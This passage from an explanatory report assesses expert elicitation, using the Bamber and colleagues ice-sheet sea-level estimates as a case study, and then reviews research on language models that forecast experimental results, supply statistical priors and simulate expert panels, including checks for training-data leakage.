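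In 2018 the same researchers held two-day meetings with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked them to suppose that the world warms by either 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and then stays at that temperature. For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, each expert gave a median and a 90% range for snow accumulation, ice flow into the sea and meltwater runoff. An ice sheet's contribution to sea level is its ice flow plus its runoff, minus its snow accumulation.

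The experts also estimated how the processes were connected. For example, each expert estimated how likely runoff from Greenland was to exceed their 95% limit if ice flow did. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 5%, but the same extreme heat could cause both. Including these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The researchers combined the experts' answers, weighting each expert by performance on 16 seed questions. Eight experts passed the calibration test and received weight. The table gives the combined median and 90% range for the rise since 2000, in centimetres.

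| By | Warming of 2 °C | Warming of 5 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2050 | 10 (1 to 27) | 12 (1 to 38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3 to 81) | 51 (7 to 178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5 to 231) | 130 (5 to 750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0 to 426) | 225 (14 to 988) |

These answers are closer to estimates of an effect than the pandemic forecasts were, because the experts were given the temperature and didn't have to guess future emissions or how strongly the climate responds to them. The medians for 2100 imply that three extra degrees would add about 25 cm, but the two ranges don't give a range for that difference. The world will also follow only one path, which may be neither of these two.

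### Partial checks on the ice-sheet estimates

The seed questions are the only direct test of the experts. In a typical one, from an earlier elicitation in 2012, experts estimated how much ice Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in a recent year. Six of the 13 experts in Washington passed, although passing with 16 questions is harder than with the usual ten. But the high estimates depend on ice sheets becoming unstable in ways nobody has measured, so seed questions can't test them.

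Seed questions also can't show whether an expert has misunderstood the main question. The researchers dropped two experts' answers because one had used different definitions of the processes and the other had misread the baseline. Four more had counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice already below the waterline that doesn't raise sea level. One of the four had a large weight, so the researchers corrected that expert's figures with a computer model.

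The researchers gave the experts a starting rate of 0.76 mm a year for 2000 to 2010. A later study of observations found a similar rate, 0.79, but this match doesn't test the experts' judgment.

Expert opinion appears to have shifted between the 2012 and 2018 panels. The 2012 panel's median for 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84, for warming of about 3.5 °C. On the closest comparable basis, the 2018 figures are 18 cm (−5 to 73) for 2 °C and 43 cm (−1 to 170) for 5 °C. Although the questions differed, Bamber and colleagues conclude that experts had come to expect a stronger response to a given temperature, and were less sure of it. They suggest that research had uncovered new ways for ice to collapse. If the 2018 panel's greater uncertainty was justified, the 2012 panel's range was too narrow.

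The weights given to experts also matter a great deal. In a pilot study that assumed 3 °C of warming, weighting the nine experts equally gave a median of 58 cm by 2100. Weighting them by performance, which relied on only two of the nine, gave 31 cm. Observations won't show for decades which estimate was closer.

Other researchers have checked expert estimates against data on past climates and modern measurements. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* started from earlier judgements about Antarctica, which implied a 90% range of 14 to 55 cm by 2100. Adding the data changed the range only to 15 to 55 cm. The judgements are therefore consistent with the data, but many other judgements would be too, because the data hardly narrowed the range.

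The experts' 2018 estimates for Antarctica fall between one model's results with and without the collapse of tall ice cliffs. The experts knew about the cliff theory, so the agreement is partly a result of drawing on the same research.

Assessments have used the elicitation mainly for the high end of the range. After adding the expansion of warmer water, melting glaciers and other sources, Bamber and colleagues put total sea-level rise by 2100 at 111 cm with 5 °C of warming (90% range 62 to 238), and advised planners to consider rises above two metres. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left the elicitation out of the main projections in its 2021 report but used it, along with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, in a separate set labelled "low confidence".

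The first real test comes in 2050, but it will be a weak one because the 90% range for 2 °C of warming is so wide. If the ice sheets kept adding 0.76 mm a year, they would contribute about 4 cm by then, and the range runs from a quarter of that to seven times as much.

### Which elicitations can be scored

An elicitation can be scored only if the outcome arrives soon and someone measures it. The energy forecasts covered at most ten years, and the British pandemic forecasts less than nine months. In a 2021 competition run by LSHTM, a London school of public health, 93 people forecast Covid cases and deaths only one to four weeks ahead. Almost none of the elicitations scored so far resemble one about ice sheets in 2200.

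This selection probably makes experts look better than they would on effects without precedent. Near questions usually come with recent data, and people who answer them get feedback. But near questions aren't always easy. The American modellers missed by a wide margin on case numbers a few days away, because cases were growing so quickly, and testing was changing so much, that a small error in the growth rate or the amount of testing made a large difference to the forecast.

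The choice of which forecasts to score can also make experts look worse. Researchers have most reason to score forecasts after a surprise, such as a pandemic or a collapse in solar panel prices. Experts who gave sensible ranges for an uneventful decade attract little attention.

The choice of cases also affects the comparison between experts and models. A trend model needs past cost data, so Meng and colleagues could compare the two methods only for technologies that had it. CMCC notes that expert judgement is often the only source for emerging technologies, for which nobody has collected such data. The models therefore outperformed the experts on the questions where decision-makers needed experts least.

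An analyst can make experts' distant estimates easier to check by also asking them for near-term forecasts. The ice-sheet experts could have forecast how much ice a particular glacier would lose by 2025, and we could now compare their forecasts with the actual loss to see whether their ranges were too narrow. But if the collapse they fear begins only after 2050, an expert who leaves it out could still forecast the early years accurately.

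## Language models as a source of estimates

Bringing human experts together is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to put the same questions to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They have used these models to predict the results of experiments, supply prior distributions and stand in for members of an expert panel. There is far more evidence on predicting experimental results than on the other two uses.

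### Predicting experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments that measured 476 effects on representative samples of Americans. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary participants and the text that real participants had seen, and asked how each would answer. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

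Like many human forecasters, though, GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Bickley in a commentary on the version published in *Nature* in 2026.

Other simulations have had similar problems. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments. But the simulated effects were often larger than the original ones, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect. GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, which are effects that depend on some other condition. Anyone using a result from one town to predict the effect in another has to judge interactions, such as how much the effect depends on enforcement.

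*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. The treatments moved the simulated groups in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons, but guessing would do at least this well about one time in nine. GPT-4o may also have learned what to expect from its training data, because the experiments tested well-known biases and the human results came out in 2022, two years before the model.

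Simulated participants can also give realistic answers while getting the effect wrong. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of two trials that promoted Covid vaccination, in Sweden and Ghana. They further trained four fairly small, openly available models on related trials and surveys. The models predicted that a cash payment in Sweden would change vaccination rates by 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 4.7. Training them on a pilot sample from the trial itself made the predicted vaccination rates realistic, but the predicted effects were no more accurate than a forecast of "no effect". The trials were too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the effects.

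### Asking for the effect directly

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six newer models to forecast effects directly rather than simulate participants. She gave them researchers' registered study plans, nearly all for randomised trials, and requested an estimate of each effect with a range around it. She compared the forecasts with 1,459 results from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026.

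The table gives the root-mean-square error, in standard deviations, for the 21 papers that appeared from May onwards. The last column excludes error due to chance in the studies themselves, for the 19 papers where she could calculate it.

| Forecast | Stated end of training data or knowledge | Error | Error without chance in the studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
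| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| "No effect" | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.19 | 0.18 |

A few large errors raise these figures. GPT-6 Astra's median error was only 0.053 standard deviations, or between two and three percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome on which people are evenly split.

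The newer models' forecasts were also much closer in size to the actual effects than GPT-4's. For three of the most recent models, when two forecasts differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the results differed by about 0.09 on average. If the forecasts had been twice as large as the actual effects, the results would have differed by 0.05. The improvement could come from better models, from asking for the effect directly or from the choice of studies.

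For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the 80% ranges, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. Human experts were rarely this well calibrated in the tests described earlier.

These results come from a selected set of studies. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the papers. She also favoured studies with detailed plans, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast.

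She also compared the models with a method based on analogues, using older data on development programmes. This method predicted each study's result from the average of other studies of the same programme and outcome. Its error was 0.19 after she rescaled the effects to make the two sets of data more comparable. GPT-6 Astra's error of 0.15 was lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Telling the models to start from a structured reference class did not consistently make them more accurate.

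Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same studies. All the models beat the "no effect" forecast. Behavioural scientists had failed to do this for nudges, but nudges have such small effects that a forecast of zero is unusually hard to beat. Other comparisons with people involve different kinds of questions. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that models predicted the results of neuroscience studies correctly 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. Vivalt also cites a July 2026 analysis that found models had probably caught up with superforecasters at predicting events such as elections.

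People can also use a model as an adviser. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), forecasters who could consult a strong model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those who could consult a weaker one, even when the researchers had designed the strong model to be overconfident and ignore base rates. But the study used only six questions, and none was about an effect.

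### Whether the model has already seen the result

A model that has read a trial's results may repeat them, so researchers need to test it on results that were not public when its training ended. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 on the unpublished studies in their collection, slightly higher than for the whole set. Vivalt tested each model only on papers that appeared after its developer's stated training cutoff.

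A paper's results may be in a model's training data even if the paper came out later, because researchers often reveal results early in seminar abstracts, slides and interviews. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper that had one. She also asked the models to report any results they could recall. They reported none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded, so this check can detect at least some leaks. Finally, she removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample. The models still forecast the remaining papers better than the average effect did, so a few leaked papers can't explain their success.

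Some of the plans contained pilot results, which could also have helped. Excluding those papers, GPT-6 Astra's error was still 0.15, compared with 0.21 for predicting "no effect".

Models also seem to stay accurate for some time after training. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than both simple rules, even though the results in the table appeared at least 19 months after its knowledge cutoff.

The Swedish vaccination trial shows why these checks matter. Batistoni and colleagues tested the models on only part of the trial's data, in which the payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, the published estimate for the whole trial. The match may be a coincidence, or GPT-4o may have seen the published result in training, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data to check.

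### Supplying prior distributions

In *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues (2024) asked several early models for prior distributions, including priors for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities. They counted how many real observations a simple statistical method would need to predict the weather as well as each prior did. In many cases the method needed none, because the prior was confident and wrong. The useful priors were mostly for larger cities, possibly because more has been written about them.

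Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested newer models on regression coefficients, which show how an outcome changes with one feature when the others stay the same. Estimating a coefficient means judging its direction and size, as with a causal effect, though not every coefficient is causal. One test used New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training. With data on 20 sales, a prior centred on the model's answers reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior centred on zero, but this advantage disappeared with 100 sales.

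They then used a fixed rule to choose 18 more problems. The model's priors reduced error by 2% to 7% on six of these and made little difference on eight. The priors increased error by 9% to 57% on the other four, although two of those used artificial data with misleading descriptions.

The model estimated the direction of effects better than their size. Zou and Liu made up three problems from formulas in physics and economics, without showing the model the formulas. The model gave the right sign for every feature that mattered and zero for the others, but many of the sizes were wrong.

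The stated uncertainty was unreliable too. Zou and Liu cite another 2026 study in which eleven models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Vivalt's models did far better, so models may be well calibrated on one kind of question but not on another.

Mixing the model's prior with a vague one kept the error within 7.5% of the best available choice in every test on the 18 problems. But this protection depends on new data, which don't yet exist for an effect without precedent.

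### Simulated panels

*Scalable Delphi* points out that a human panel is hard to bring back when the evidence changes. An analyst can question a simulated panel again at any time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human experts, and recommends a structured process like the ones used with people.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of panel. It builds nine models of how AI might increase the damage from cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. The effect of AI is the change in expected damage compared with a world where it gives attackers no meaningful help.

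Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to give estimates for one model, about ransomware. Each had to make up to 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. To cover all nine models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

For the ransomware model, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but often much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. They therefore estimated a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the AI in the question became more capable. Their ranges were also narrower than the human experts' ranges, especially for the most capable AI, where there was the least experience to draw on.

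Nobody knows the true figures, so this comparison can show whether the panels agree but not which is more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Many answers from one source

Five imaginary experts produced by the same model may not be much more useful than one. In Zou and Liu's tests, the errors in repeated answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even when the researchers reworded the question or used a model from another company. By the formula used earlier for human panels, 20 answers this highly correlated are equivalent to between 1.01 and 1.08 independent ones. The figure for 20 experts like those on Cooke's panels is 2.4, though he measured correlation differently. Zou and Liu also found that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one.

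Much of the shared error came from the models' tendency to report how an outcome varies with a feature overall, instead of how it varies when other features stay the same. For example, houses with more bedrooms cost more partly because they are larger, so an extra bedroom may add little to the price of a house of a given size. Similarly, when asked about a tobacco law, a model might report how smoking differs between countries with and without the law, instead of the law's effect. Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem.

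Selby and colleagues found that asking models to answer as experts in different subfields made no noticeable difference to the models' priors. Zou and Liu did not test imaginary experts. Bickley warns that agreement generated by a model can hide real disagreement that would be useful to know about.

Models also learn from the same published studies as human experts, so they may share the experts' tendency to exaggerate effects. Averaging model and human estimates can still reduce their other errors. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

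### Sensitivity to wording

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't react as people do when a small rewording changes a question's meaning. Forecasts based on full study plans seem steadier. In Vivalt's tests, repeating the same request gave answers with an average correlation of 0.97, and two alternative prompts made little difference to accuracy.

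A steady answer may also mean that the model has ignored something important. Zou and Liu kept the names of the features but shuffled their descriptions. On 17 of 28 problems, the model's answers hardly changed, because it had relied on the names. If a new law shares its name with a familiar one but works differently, a model might estimate the effect of the familiar law.

### Effects unlike any in the training data

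The studies that Vivalt used included trials of tutoring, help for job seekers and payments for taking medication. Their results were new, but many earlier trials had tested similar treatments. The models' accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well they would predict the effect of a law that no country has tried, and the same is true of human forecasts of trials. Researchers could learn more by sorting trials by how closely they resemble earlier ones and checking how quickly accuracy falls as the resemblance decreases.

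A language model may still help estimate steps in a causal chain that have been observed before, such as how smokers respond to the price of cigarettes.

Researchers can't easily use past cases to test how well current models estimate the effects of laws without precedent. Plain packaging would be a good test, but the training data of a current model probably includes Chipty's analysis and the arguments that followed. Researchers would instead have to record models' forecasts for laws about to take effect, then wait several years and estimate what the laws did. By then, developers will probably have replaced the models.
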